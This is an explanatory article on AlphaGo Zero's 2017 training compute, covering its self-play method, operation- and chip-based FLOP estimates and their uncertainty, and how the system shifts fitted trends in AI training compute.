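# AlphaGo Zero's training compute: the largest known AI training run of 2017

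## What was AlphaGo Zero, and what counts as its training compute?

AlphaGo Zero was a program that played the board game Go. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, announced it in October 2017. No AI system published by then, including language models, had taken more computation to train. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into producing the trained program. DeepMind never gave a total for AlphaGo Zero, but outside estimates put it at about 1.5e23 to 3.4e23 (1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros). *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, lists AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master as the first two models above 1e23, with more than ten times the training compute of any earlier model.

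Nearly all of those operations went into practice games the program played against itself. Excluding these games would reduce the count to less than one percent of the usual figure, and AlphaGo Zero would no longer hold the 2017 record for training compute. The definition of training therefore matters more here than for most models.

### How the program learned

Earlier versions of AlphaGo started by imitating human players. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned entirely from games it played against itself, as Silver and Hassabis describe in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give the technical account in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in Nature the same month.

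The core of the program is one neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is the board, encoded as 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Eight grids show the player's stones now and over the previous seven turns, eight show the opponent's, and one marks whose turn it is. The network outputs 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win.

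A network like this can play by itself, but only moderately well by DeepMind's standards. To play better, the program looks ahead, but it cannot examine every possible continuation. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, explained to Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Eric Jang* that with roughly 361 options per turn and games of up to 300 moves, there are far more continuations than atoms in the universe. The program therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of promising continuations one simulation at a time.

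Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions already reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U = c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

P is the probability that the network first gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the visit counts into new move probabilities. These are usually much better than the network's first guess, and the network improves by learning from them.

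In self-play, the program chooses both sides' moves this way. For every position, it stores the board, the search's probabilities (π) and, once the game ends, the winner (z). Some randomness in the first 30 moves keeps the games varied. The program resigns clearly lost games to save computation.

Meanwhile a separate process trains the network on the stored games. It draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights to reduce this error:

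(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term shrinks as the network's predicted result v approaches the real result, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities p approach those of the search. Each adjustment to the network is a gradient update. The network thus learns to predict, without searching, what 1,600 simulations would have found, and the next search starts from a better prediction.

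After every 1,000 updates, the latest version of the network, called a checkpoint, plays 400 games against the best version so far. It takes over generating self-play games only if it wins more than 55% of them. *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a commentary on the site Modern Descartes, explains these numbers statistically. Between two equal players, the number of wins in 400 games has a standard deviation of 10, so a checkpoint that is no better than the current best would rarely win more than 220 games, or 55%, which is two standard deviations above an even score.

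### The two runs

DeepMind ran this loop from scratch twice for the published results, first with a smaller network and then with a larger one.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 residual blocks | 40 residual blocks |
| Duration | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

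A residual block is a pair of layers with a shortcut around them, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The networks had 19 and 39 of these blocks, plus an opening layer that brings the usual counts to 20 and 40. AlphaGo Lee was the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started with human games and it used some hand-made input features.

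The compute figure is for the 40-day run. It is easy to attribute it to the three-day run by mistake, because that run produced the better-known 100–0 score. The longer run played about six times as many games and used a network that took about twice as much compute to evaluate. If the games were of similar length, the three-day run used roughly a twelfth of the compute.

According to the paper, AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. That figure doesn't cover training, for which the Modern Descartes commentary puts the self-play hardware at around 2,000 TPUs.

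### Operations and units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. Floating point is the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. OpenAI measures large totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64e19 FLOP. A model trained with 3e23 FLOP therefore took about 3,500 petaflop/s-days.

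The basic unit of compute in running a neural network is the forward pass, one evaluation of one input. AlphaGo Zero's architecture determines how many floating-point operations (FLOP) each pass takes. A typical layer applies 256 filters at each of the board's 361 points, and each filter covers a 3-by-3 patch across 256 input channels. That takes 2 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 361, or about 426 million FLOP, where the 2 accounts for one multiplication and one addition. The 40-block network has 78 such layers, so a forward pass takes about 33 billion FLOP.

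Learning from a position takes about three times as much compute as evaluating it, because training adds a backward pass through the network after the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and on each layer's input, and that each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass.

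Many of the operations used to train AlphaGo Zero were probably integer operations rather than floating-point ones. Google's first-generation TPU worked in 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. That is precise enough for evaluating positions but too coarse for gradient updates, which accumulate tiny changes to the weights. Silver and colleagues do not name the chips that generated the self-play games, but they were very likely first-generation TPUs. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess, used 5,000 of those for self-play and 64 second-generation TPUs for training the network.

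Both of the main public counts treat an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP. In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI count every addition or multiplication once "regardless of numerical precision" and concede that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Epoch AI, in *Estimation*, the guide to its database, likewise reports integer operations for older models where those were relevant and applies no discount for low precision. The convention is reasonable for measuring how much arithmetic a model took, but it is a poor guide to cost. An 8-bit multiplication needs much less circuitry and energy than a 32-bit one, so a FLOP in AlphaGo Zero's total was probably cheaper than a FLOP in the total of a model trained on graphics cards.

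### Does playing count as training?

During self-play, the network's weights stay fixed while the program evaluates positions and picks moves, as it would in a match against a human. Running a trained model this way is usually called inference, and estimates of training compute normally leave it out. Self-play differs from other inference because its output becomes the training data.

Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI states in its published methods whether self-play counts as training compute. Epoch AI's definition of its training-compute field even refers to calculation from "backpropagation gradient updates", which, read literally, would exclude self-play. But both clearly count it, because only self-play can explain how far their figures exceed the compute used for the updates. The longer run made 3.1 million updates on 2,048 positions each. At three forward passes per position, the updates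 come to about 6.3e20 FLOP, or 7 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez place AlphaGo Zero some 300,000 times above AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that they put at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which implies around 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. Rahman and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero above 1e23 FLOP, at least 150 times the compute for the updates alone.

Some people consider the resulting comparisons unfair. In an online forum discussion about trends in model size, one participant remarked that AlphaZero had taken almost five orders of magnitude more compute than AlexNet despite having fewer parameters (adjustable weights). Another replied that AlexNet's total covered only training on existing pictures, while AlphaZero's also included generating its data, at 800 forward passes per move and about 200 moves per game. They added that the totals would have been much closer if both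 systems had learned from human-made examples. The first participant agreed and proposed counting compute for gradient updates separately from compute for creating data of sufficient quality.

AlphaGo Zero was the largest known training run of 2017 if we count all the computation that went into making a model, but not if we count only the computation used to adjust its weights. By the narrower count, its total would be 7 petaflop/s-days, which is still more than a thousand times AlexNet's but less than the 79 that Amodei and Hernandez give for Google's neural machine translation system.

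The inclusive count better measures what it takes to produce a given system. AlphaGo Zero had to generate its training data during training, because each round of games depended on the network that the previous rounds had produced. However, this count creates an asymmetry with models that learn from people. Silver and colleagues also trained a 20-block network on human games from the online Go server KGS. A compute estimate for that network would include only the gradient updates, because the people who played the games used no FLOP.

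### What the count leaves out

The figure covers one successful run. Epoch AI defines training compute as the compute for the final version of a system and advises against counting "tweak runs", partly because developers seldom report them. Amodei and Hernandez also measure the compute behind a single model. The figure therefore excludes any failed attempts at DeepMind and the tuning that Silver and colleagues mention. They chose the tree search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then chose them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. The three-day run was thus partly a tuning run for the larger one, and adding it would raise the total by about 8%.

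Matches against other programs are ordinary inference and do not count either. The 400-game checkpoint tests are harder to classify because they produced no training data but determined which network would produce it. With a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, the longer run would have needed about 3,100 tests, or 1.24 million games. That is about 4% of the number of self-play games, which is negligible when compute estimates differ by a factor of two.

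## Where does the figure of about 3e23 FLOP come from, and how uncertain is it?

DeepMind published enough about AlphaGo Zero for outsiders to estimate its training compute in two ways, but not to determine it exactly. An operation count multiplies the FLOP in one forward pass by the number of passes. A hardware count multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the program achieves. The operation count gives about 3.3e23 FLOP. Plausible hardware counts range from 1.5e23 to 5.9e23 FLOP, mostly because DeepMind never said how many chips it used to play the games.

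### The published figures

OpenAI's estimate comes from Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and compute* (May 2018), which plots 15 systems and prints calculations for 11 of them. AlphaGo Zero is not one of the 11, so readers have to infer its compute from the reported increase of more than 300,000 times since AlexNet, which implies at least 1,740 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5e23 FLOP.

The value plotted in OpenAI's chart is probably somewhat higher. Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to the chart. Lyzhov put DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar at 2.0e23 FLOP, "about the same as AlphaGo Zero", and Google's chatbot Meena at 1.8e23, slightly below it. Both comparisons imply about 2e23 for AlphaGo Zero. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which hold several chips, and corrected AlphaStar to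 6e22. The correction doesn't change the AlphaGo Zero value, which Lyzhov used only for comparison. But most of the uncertainty in AlphaGo Zero's own hardware count also comes from not knowing how many chips each machine had.

OpenAI aimed for its estimate to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3, so a true value of 3e23 FLOP would be compatible with it, though OpenAI's own figure is different.

People usually cite Epoch AI's database for the higher figure, about 3.4e23 FLOP. The database grew out of a dataset that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues assembled from published papers in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They expected most of their compute values to be accurate within a factor of about two. To account for this uncertainty when fitting trends, they multiplied each value by a random number between ½ and 2.

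Epoch AI now uses wider bands, each meant as a 90% interval:

| Label | Error either way | What it would mean for 3.4e23 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 1.1e23 to 1.0e24 |
| Likely | 10x | 3.4e22 to 3.4e24 |
| Speculative | 31x | 1.1e22 to 1.1e25 |

The label depends on how much Epoch AI has to assume. Its example of a "Likely" estimate is the one for MedBERT, a medical language model, because the developers did not report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4's estimate is "Speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. By these criteria, an estimate for AlphaGo Zero based on counting operations looks "Confident", meaning within a factor of three, while one based only on hardware would be "Likely" at best. Even the narrowest range around Epoch AI's 3.4e23 FLOP includes OpenAI's 1.5e23, so the two figures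 don't really conflict.

### Counting the operations

The operation count starts with one forward pass of the 40-block network. The 78 main layers take about 3.32e10 FLOP, and the smaller opening layer and the output layers add about 0.1%.

The table in Epoch AI's article *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the right convolution formula for recalculating a layer's compute. The formula in Epoch AI's database documentation leaves out the filter size and, for this network, would overestimate each layer's compute by a factor of 40.

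The self-play total is then:

29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.32e10 FLOP ≈ 3.3e23 FLOP

Silver and colleagues report the number of games, the number of simulations and the network's design, but not the average length of a game. The figure of 211 moves comes from Dan Huang's *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), which uses it as an estimate for Go games in general. Other outsiders have assumed 200 or 250 moves, which would give 3.1e23 or 3.9e23 FLOP.

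Gradient updates add about 6e20 FLOP, or 0.2% of the self-play total. The program trained on about as many positions as it played, with 6.3 billion sampled for training and 6.1 billion moves played. The share is small because generating each position took 1,600 forward passes, while learning from it took the equivalent of three.

An early measurement supports both the estimate of compute per network pass and the claim that self-play used most of the compute. Within days of DeepMind's announcement, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end consumer graphics card. *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017), his post to the Computer-go mailing list, reports that the card evaluated 2,000 batches of eight positions in 93 seconds. At 3.32e10 FLOP per position, that is 5.7e12 FLOP per second, roughly half the card's peak speed and a normal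 utilisation for this kind of network.

At that rate, one self-play move would take 9.3 seconds, and all 29 million games would take about 1,700 years. Pascutto also estimated that the card could train a new checkpoint in 4.5 hours but would need 8.5 days to play the 400 games that test it. The post ends with "Someone please tell me I missed a factor of 100", but nobody on the list found such an error. DeepMind finished much sooner because it used so many machines.

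### Counting the chips

Silver and colleagues report that the gradient updates ran on 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers. For self-play, they report only the speed, about 0.4 seconds per search of 1,600 simulations.

Dan Huang inferred the number of machines from that speed. At 0.4 seconds per move, one machine can play 648,000 moves in 72 hours. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, or about 1.03 billion moves at 211 per game, so it needed 1,595 machines. Huang then multiplied by four TPUs per machine to get 6,380 TPUs. This multiplication is the weak step, because Silver and colleagues describe a machine with four TPUs when they discuss matches against other programs, but never say that the self-play machines were built the same way.

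Brian Lee did nearly the same calculation in the Modern Descartes commentary *AlphaGo Zero*, using 5 million games of 250 moves, and also got about 2,000. But Lee assumed one TPU per search, so this result means 2,000 TPUs, not 2,000 machines with four TPUs each. Lee adds that Aja Huang, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the paper, confirmed the number. This is the only evidence from inside DeepMind, and it favours one TPU per machine. However, it is secondhand, and Huang may have been confirming only the number of machines, not the number of TPUs in each.

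The three-day run can be used to test the two chip counts. Its 20-block network needs about 1.6e10 FLOP per pass, so an operation count for the whole run gives 2.7e22 FLOP. The first-generation TPU peaked at 92e12 8-bit operations per second. To do that much work in three days, 2,000 of them would have needed 56% utilisation, and 6,380 would have needed 18%. Both are possible, but 56% is closer to what one would expect of a large, carefully engineered project.

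For the 40-day run, Dan Huang assumed that each move took twice as long, 0.8 seconds, because the larger network has twice as many layers. This implies about 1,400 machines. With OpenAI's usual utilisation of 33%, the total is 1.5e23 FLOP if each machine had one TPU and 5.9e23 if each had four.

However, Silver and colleagues give 0.4 seconds per search without distinguishing between the two networks. If searches with the larger network also took 0.4 seconds, the run needed only about 700 machines. Each machine must then have had more than one TPU, unless the search skipped many evaluations, because 1,600 passes through the 40-block network require 5.3e13 operations, which would take a single TPU 0.58 seconds even at full speed.

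| Time per move | TPUs per machine | TPUs in total | Compute at 33% utilisation | Utilisation needed for 3.3e23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 1 | 1,400 | 1.5e23 | 72% |
| 0.8 s | 4 | 5,700 | 5.9e23 | 18% |
| 0.4 s | 4 | 2,800 | 3.0e23 | 36% |
| 0.4 s | 1 | 700 | 0.7e23 | 145% (impossible) |

The close match in the third row is weak evidence because it depends on a 33% utilisation that OpenAI chose for training on GPUs, and self-play on TPUs is a different kind of work. Exchanging updates between chips is one of the things that slows down large training runs, and self-play doesn't require it during a game because the weights stay fixed. In tests of convolutional networks on single GPUs, Epoch AI measured utilisations between 30% and 75%, and it considers anything higher very unlikely. 72% would be near the top of that range.

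Tree search can also leave a chip idle, because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones, while the TPU works best on batches of eight positions. Brian Lee explains that DeepMind solved this by recording a temporary loss for every position awaiting evaluation. The next simulation then avoids that branch and finds a different position, so the program can fill a batch and prepare the next one while the TPU is working. It is unknown how well this kept the chips busy.

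These hardware counts are also not fully independent of the operation count. The number of machines is derived from the number of moves, so longer games would raise both estimates by the same proportion. An independent check would need a chip count from DeepMind, and the closest available is Aja Huang's figure of 2,000 TPUs. If DeepMind kept all 2,000 running for the full 40 days, the total would be 2.1e23 FLOP at 33% utilisation. Reaching 3.3e23 FLOP would require 51% utilisation.

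DeepMind reported in December 2017 that it had used 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero. Running that many for 40 days at 33% utilisation would give 5.2e23 FLOP. But AlphaZero was trained separately and had a different workload, including 800 simulations per move instead of AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 and 700,000 batches instead of 3.1 million. The number of chips also depends partly on how soon the developer wants to finish, since twice as many can generate the same games in about half the time. AlphaZero's chip count is therefore weak evidence of how many chips DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier project.

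### What could move the estimate

Ranked by how far they could move a total, the main unknowns are:

| Unknown | Estimate affected | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs per self-play machine (1 or 4) | Hardware count | factor of 4 |
| Utilisation (30% to 75%) | Hardware count | factor of 2.5 |
| Time per move, larger network (0.4 or 0.8 s) | Hardware count | factor of 2 |
| Average game length (150 to 300 moves) | Both | factor of 2 |
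| Simulations that needed no new evaluation | Operation count | unknown, only downwards |
| Checkpoint tests | Both | about +4% |

The three largest uncertainties affect only the hardware-based estimate, which shows why OpenAI and Epoch AI both prefer to count operations when they can. For the few models where Epoch AI could apply both methods, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7, but such a comparison requires reasonably good information about the hardware.

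Game length matters most for the operation count. The range in the table is a guess, because DeepMind let the program resign, which shortened games, but disabled resignation in 10% of them, which made those longer. It did this to check that the program was not resigning too many games it could have won. Those games continued until both sides passed or the game reached 722 moves. The earliest networks also played almost at random, so their games need not have been as long as those of strong players. An average of 150 moves would give 2.3e23 FLOP, and 300 would give 4.6e23.

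The number of network evaluations per move is harder to determine. The operation count includes one forward pass for each of the 1,600 simulations, but some simulations didn't need one. When a simulation reached the end of a game, the program scored the position by the rules. In the 40-day run, it also used a transposition table to reuse stored results for positions that the search had already reached through a different order of moves. After each move, the program kept the part of the search tree below the move it had chosen. This saved computation if DeepMind's 1,600 simulations included visits carried over from the previous search, but not if they were all new. Silver and colleagues don't specify which was the case.

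If a quarter of the simulations needed no new evaluation, the total would fall to 2.4e23. If half needed none, it would be 1.6e23, close to the minimum implied by OpenAI's chart. Since these savings can only lower the count, and the checkpoint tests add just 4%, the true total is more likely below 3.3e23 than above it, unless the games were much longer than 211 moves. "About 3e23" is a fair summary if it is treated as accurate only to within a factor of two. A total below 1e23 would be hard to reach, since it would take something like an average game of 150 moves and a search that skipped 60% of its evaluations.

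## How far ahead was it, for how long, and what did it do to the measured trend?

AlphaGo Zero took about 3e23 FLOP to train, roughly 44 times as much as the largest language system known in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3 passed it in May 2020 if the lower estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute are right, but if the higher estimates are right, no system did until August 2021 or slightly later. Including a system so far above the rest also affects any fitted growth trend, and in 2024 Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero out of its trend for the largest models.

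### Comparison with other systems

The table uses 3e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Most of the other figures come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, and the one for Google's translation system comes from OpenAI.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's neural translation system | September 2016 | 6.8e21 | 1/44 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | about 1.5e23 | 1/2 |
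| Transformer (translation) | June 2017 | 7.4e18 | 1/41,000 |
| **AlphaGo Zero** | October 2017 | about 3e23 | 1 |
| GPT-2 (language) | February 2019 | 1.9e21 | 1/160 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft) | October 2019 | 6e22 to 1.1e23 | 1/5 to 1/3 |
| Meena (chatbot) | January 2020 | 1.1e23 | 1/3 |
| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | about equal |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (language) | August 2021 | 3.7e23 | 1.2 times |
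| Grok 3 (language) | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 1,200 times |
| Grok 4 (language) | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 1,700 times |

The translation system was the largest known system before AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but its compute figure is rough. OpenAI started from a run on 96 GPUs for nine days, which comes to about 2.1e20 FLOP at 33% utilisation. Google's production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI used the geometric mean of that range, about 32. AlphaGo Zero's lead would be 140-fold if the multiplier were 10 and 14-fold if it were 100.

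With AlphaGo Zero at 3e23 FLOP, its lead over language systems was anywhere from 14-fold to about 41,000-fold, depending on the system chosen and the estimate of its compute. The highest figure comes from the original Transformer, the network design that later language models adopted. Google trained it on 300,000 batches of about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI calculates 3.1e8 FLOP per token for a forward pass and three times that for training, which gives about 7e18 FLOP in total. OpenAI lists the Transformer among important results that needed only modest compute, so the 41,000-fold gap compares the year's largest run with a small one. The largest language system that Epoch AI lists from 2017 is MoE-Multi, a Google Brain model from January, at 9.4e19 FLOP, or about 1/3,200 of AlphaGo Zero.

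Most of the jump came with AlphaGo Master, which used about 22 times as much compute as the translation system. AlphaGo Zero then used roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Master.

All these ratios include self-play, as the 2024 figures from Rahman and colleagues did. Epoch AI has apparently stopped counting self-play since then. Its newer list, with entries up to September 2025, gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master 3.4e20. The list doesn't explain the change, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database documentation doesn't mention it. The new entries probably cover only gradient updates. For AlphaGo Zero, those come to within 3% of the new figure, and leaving out self-play would fit the literal wording of Epoch AI's definition.

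By that count, AlphaGo Zero never held the record. Four earlier systems on the same list used more compute, including the translation system, which used ten times as much, and AlphaGo Lee, which used three times as much. AlphaGo Lee's higher figure is odd, and the two AlphaGo entries may come from different estimation methods.

### When other systems overtook it

The first apparent challenger was AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program of 2019, but estimates of its compute differed by a factor of 40. One early calculation assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each, on 16 TPUs per agent. That gave 2.4e24 FLOP, eight times AlphaGo Zero's total. Lyzhov, in the discussion below *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that this misread DeepMind's blog post, since the 14 days covered all the agents together. Using the later Nature paper, Lyzhov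 assumed 12 agents training for 44 days, each on 32 TPU boards:

12 × 44 days × 32 boards × 4.2e14 FLOP per second × 33% ≈ 2.0e23 FLOP

The 32 were in fact chips, four to a board, which is why the estimate was later corrected to 6e22. Epoch AI's current entry is 1.1e23, higher but still well below AlphaGo Zero's.

Lyzhov's figure for Meena, Google's chatbot of January 2020, has a similar problem. It is based on four TPU cores per board, which makes 512 boards from 2,048 cores, but a third-generation board has eight. Correcting this halves the estimate from 1.8e23 to 0.9e23 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's 1.1e23. The uncorrected figure would have put Meena above the lowest estimates for AlphaGo Zero.

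GPT-3, at 3.14e23 FLOP, is the first system that may have been larger. If AlphaGo Zero took 1.5e23 to 2e23, as OpenAI's chart suggests, GPT-3 passed it in May 2020 with 1.5 to 2 times the compute. If it took 3.4e23, Epoch AI's earlier estimate, GPT-3 fell 8% short, and the first larger model was Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which AI21 Labs announced in August 2021. If its games averaged 300 moves, its total was 4.6e23, and it held the record until Google's FLAN 137B, at 2.0e24, in September 2021. An 8% difference is too small to show which of two systems was larger when one of the estimates could be off by a factor of two. It is safer to say that AlphaGo Zero held the record for at least two years and seven months, and for just under four years at most.

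A training run of 3e23 FLOP is small for a leading laboratory today. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP. It also counts at least 324 models that were probably above 1e23 FLOP by then. AFM-on-device, which Apple designed to run on its phones, took 4.5e23 FLOP.

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5e26. There may well be larger ones, since many developers don't publish enough to estimate their training compute. Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023.

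### How one system changes a trend line

To measure growth, researchers usually plot the logarithm of each system's compute against its publication date and fit a straight line. If t is the date in years and y is the base-10 logarithm of compute, the slope of the line is

Σ(t − mean t)(y − mean y) / Σ(t − mean t)²

and the doubling time in months is 3.6 divided by that slope. The factor (t − mean t) gives a system more influence the further it is from the middle of the period. An unusually high point near the end makes the line steeper, and one near the beginning makes it flatter. In the middle, it raises the whole line without tilting it much. AlphaGo Zero has been in all three positions as researchers have added newer systems.

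AlphaGo Zero came near the end of the period covered by OpenAI's 2018 analysis. OpenAI fitted a doubling time of 3.4 months to 15 systems, equivalent to growth of about 11.5 times a year. AlphaGo Zero was not the only reason for the steep slope, because compute had already grown 13,600-fold from AlexNet in September 2012 to the translation system in September 2016, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months. The 2017 Go programs continued the trend at that rate for another year. If DeepMind had not trained them, and no other system had used more compute than the translation system by the end of 2017, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 4.6 months.

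OpenAI thought this growth could continue for several more years. It noted that the largest runs used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, and that companies already owned much larger fleets of chips for running trained models. It also suggested that other applications as large as AlphaGo Zero "may already be happening in a production context".

Lyzhov found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Lyzhov estimated that staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, and concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

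Compute did stop growing at OpenAI's rate, but Lyzhov's finding that it almost stopped growing altogether depends on starting from AlphaGo Zero. If we start from the translation system instead, compute grew about 45-fold by GPT-3, or 5.5 doublings in 44 months. That is one doubling every eight months, less than half as fast as OpenAI's trend.

Sevilla and colleagues reached a similar rate in 2022 with a much larger dataset. They separated unusually large systems from the rest and fitted each group before and after AlphaZero's publication in December 2017:

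| Systems | Doubling time to December 2017 | Doubling time from then to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Large-scale | 3.0 months | 8.7 months |

Only the large systems slowed down. The 3.0-month figure comes from just seven systems, the first and last of which were DeepMind Go programs. Its trend line ends at about 3e23 FLOP in December 2017, while the line for the later large systems begins on the same date at about 1e22, about 30 times lower. A single line through the large systems of both periods gives a doubling time of 10.7 months, longer than in either period alone, because it also spans that drop.

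The grouping is somewhat subjective because Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They favor the explanation that a separate class of expensive projects began around 2015, but say they are not confident in the distinction.

### Whether to leave it out

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a trend to record-setting systems only, meaning those that used more compute than anything before them. For 2016 to 2022, they report it with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero:

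| | Both included | Both excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Number of record-setting systems | 7 | 9 |
| Doubling time | 8.5 months | 7.5 months |
| R² | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Growth per year, 95% interval | 2 to 40 times | 2 to 4 times |

Removing two systems increases the number of records because some later systems used more compute than every earlier system except AlphaGo Zero. R² is the share of the variation in compute that the line accounts for. The doubling time hardly changes, but the line fits much better and the interval is much narrower. The paper's text gives a "one-year doubling time" for the trend with both systems included, but its table gives 8.5 months. The table shows a much smaller effect from removing them than the text suggests.

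Epoch AI's 2024 analysis uses a broader group, the models that were among the ten largest when they came out. Their compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, whether or not the two Go programs are included. The formula predicts this, since 2017 is in the middle of the period.

Including the two programs changes the result when the fitted growth rate is allowed to vary over time. With both programs included, growth slows at the start of 2018 to 3.3 times a year. Without them, Epoch AI still finds a slowdown, but growth after 2018 is 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI excluded them as "non-central examples of modern machine learning", because they play games, learned through intensive reinforcement learning (learning from the results of their own play) and used most of their compute to generate data. It was also concerned that two systems could distort the whole trend. Overall,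 it recommends describing recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year.

The low figure of 3.3 also depends on the shape of the fitted line. Epoch AI's bent line has to be continuous, so the Go programs raise the starting point of the part after 2018 and flatten its slope. Epoch AI also tried a line that can jump up or down at the break. With both programs included, this line gives recent growth of 4.35 times a year and scores better than the bent line on both measures Epoch AI used to compare them. The rate can therefore be between 4 and 5 even with AlphaGo Zero in the data.

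There is a good case for keeping AlphaGo Zero in the trend. A company chose to pay for the AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero training runs, and people track the largest models to learn how much compute developers are willing to use. For this reason, Sevilla and colleagues by default remove only systems with unusually low compute. Dropping the highest points because they don't fit also makes growth look more regular than it was. If Epoch AI's objection is to game-playing and reinforcement learning, it should also apply to AlphaStar and to OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. But Epoch AI names only the two Go programs as exclusions.

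For forecasting, though, the trend without them has done better. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 3.3 times a year would have led to a largest run of 1.4e26 FLOP by July 2025, and growth of 4.2 times a year to one of 4.8e26. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5.0e26. This is only one comparison, and the faster trend fits less well if it is extended. Grok 4 was still the largest run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, and if there had been nothing larger by then, average growth since GPT-3 would have fallen to about 3.2 times a year. More likely, developers have trained larger models without publishing the details.

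The dispute has little effect on Epoch AI's newer figures. Its list of notable models since 2010 contains 428 systems, too many for one or two to change the slope much, and AlphaGo Zero's revised entry of 6.5e20 FLOP no longer stands out. Epoch AI's headline gives the growth rate for that list as 4.4 times a year, while its regression table gives 4.7. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the largest language models, which exclude AlphaGo Zero by definition, has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

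## Why did a Go program use more compute than any language model, and were games the frontier?

AlphaGo Zero could use so much compute because it generated its own training data through self-play, and thousands of chips could share that work with little communication between them. Language systems in 2017 had no comparable use for that many chips. DeepMind also had access to Google's TPUs and was willing to spend heavily on a single program. These reasons have more to do with self-play and one laboratory's priorities than with games in general. Later programs learned to play Go very well with far less compute.

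### Turning chips into training data

AlphaGo Zero could always play more games to train on, and the games got better as the network improved. A model that learns from a fixed dataset eventually gains little from going through it again. DeepMind could also use more compute to run more simulations per move, which gave the network better moves to imitate.

AlphaGo Zero needed many games partly because each one contains little information about who is winning. Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, which introduced the open-source program KataGo, that a whole game provides only one noisy win-or-loss result. AlphaGo Zero used about 1e16 FLOP for each of its 29 million games. The move probabilities from its search were a richer signal, but each set took 1,600 simulations.

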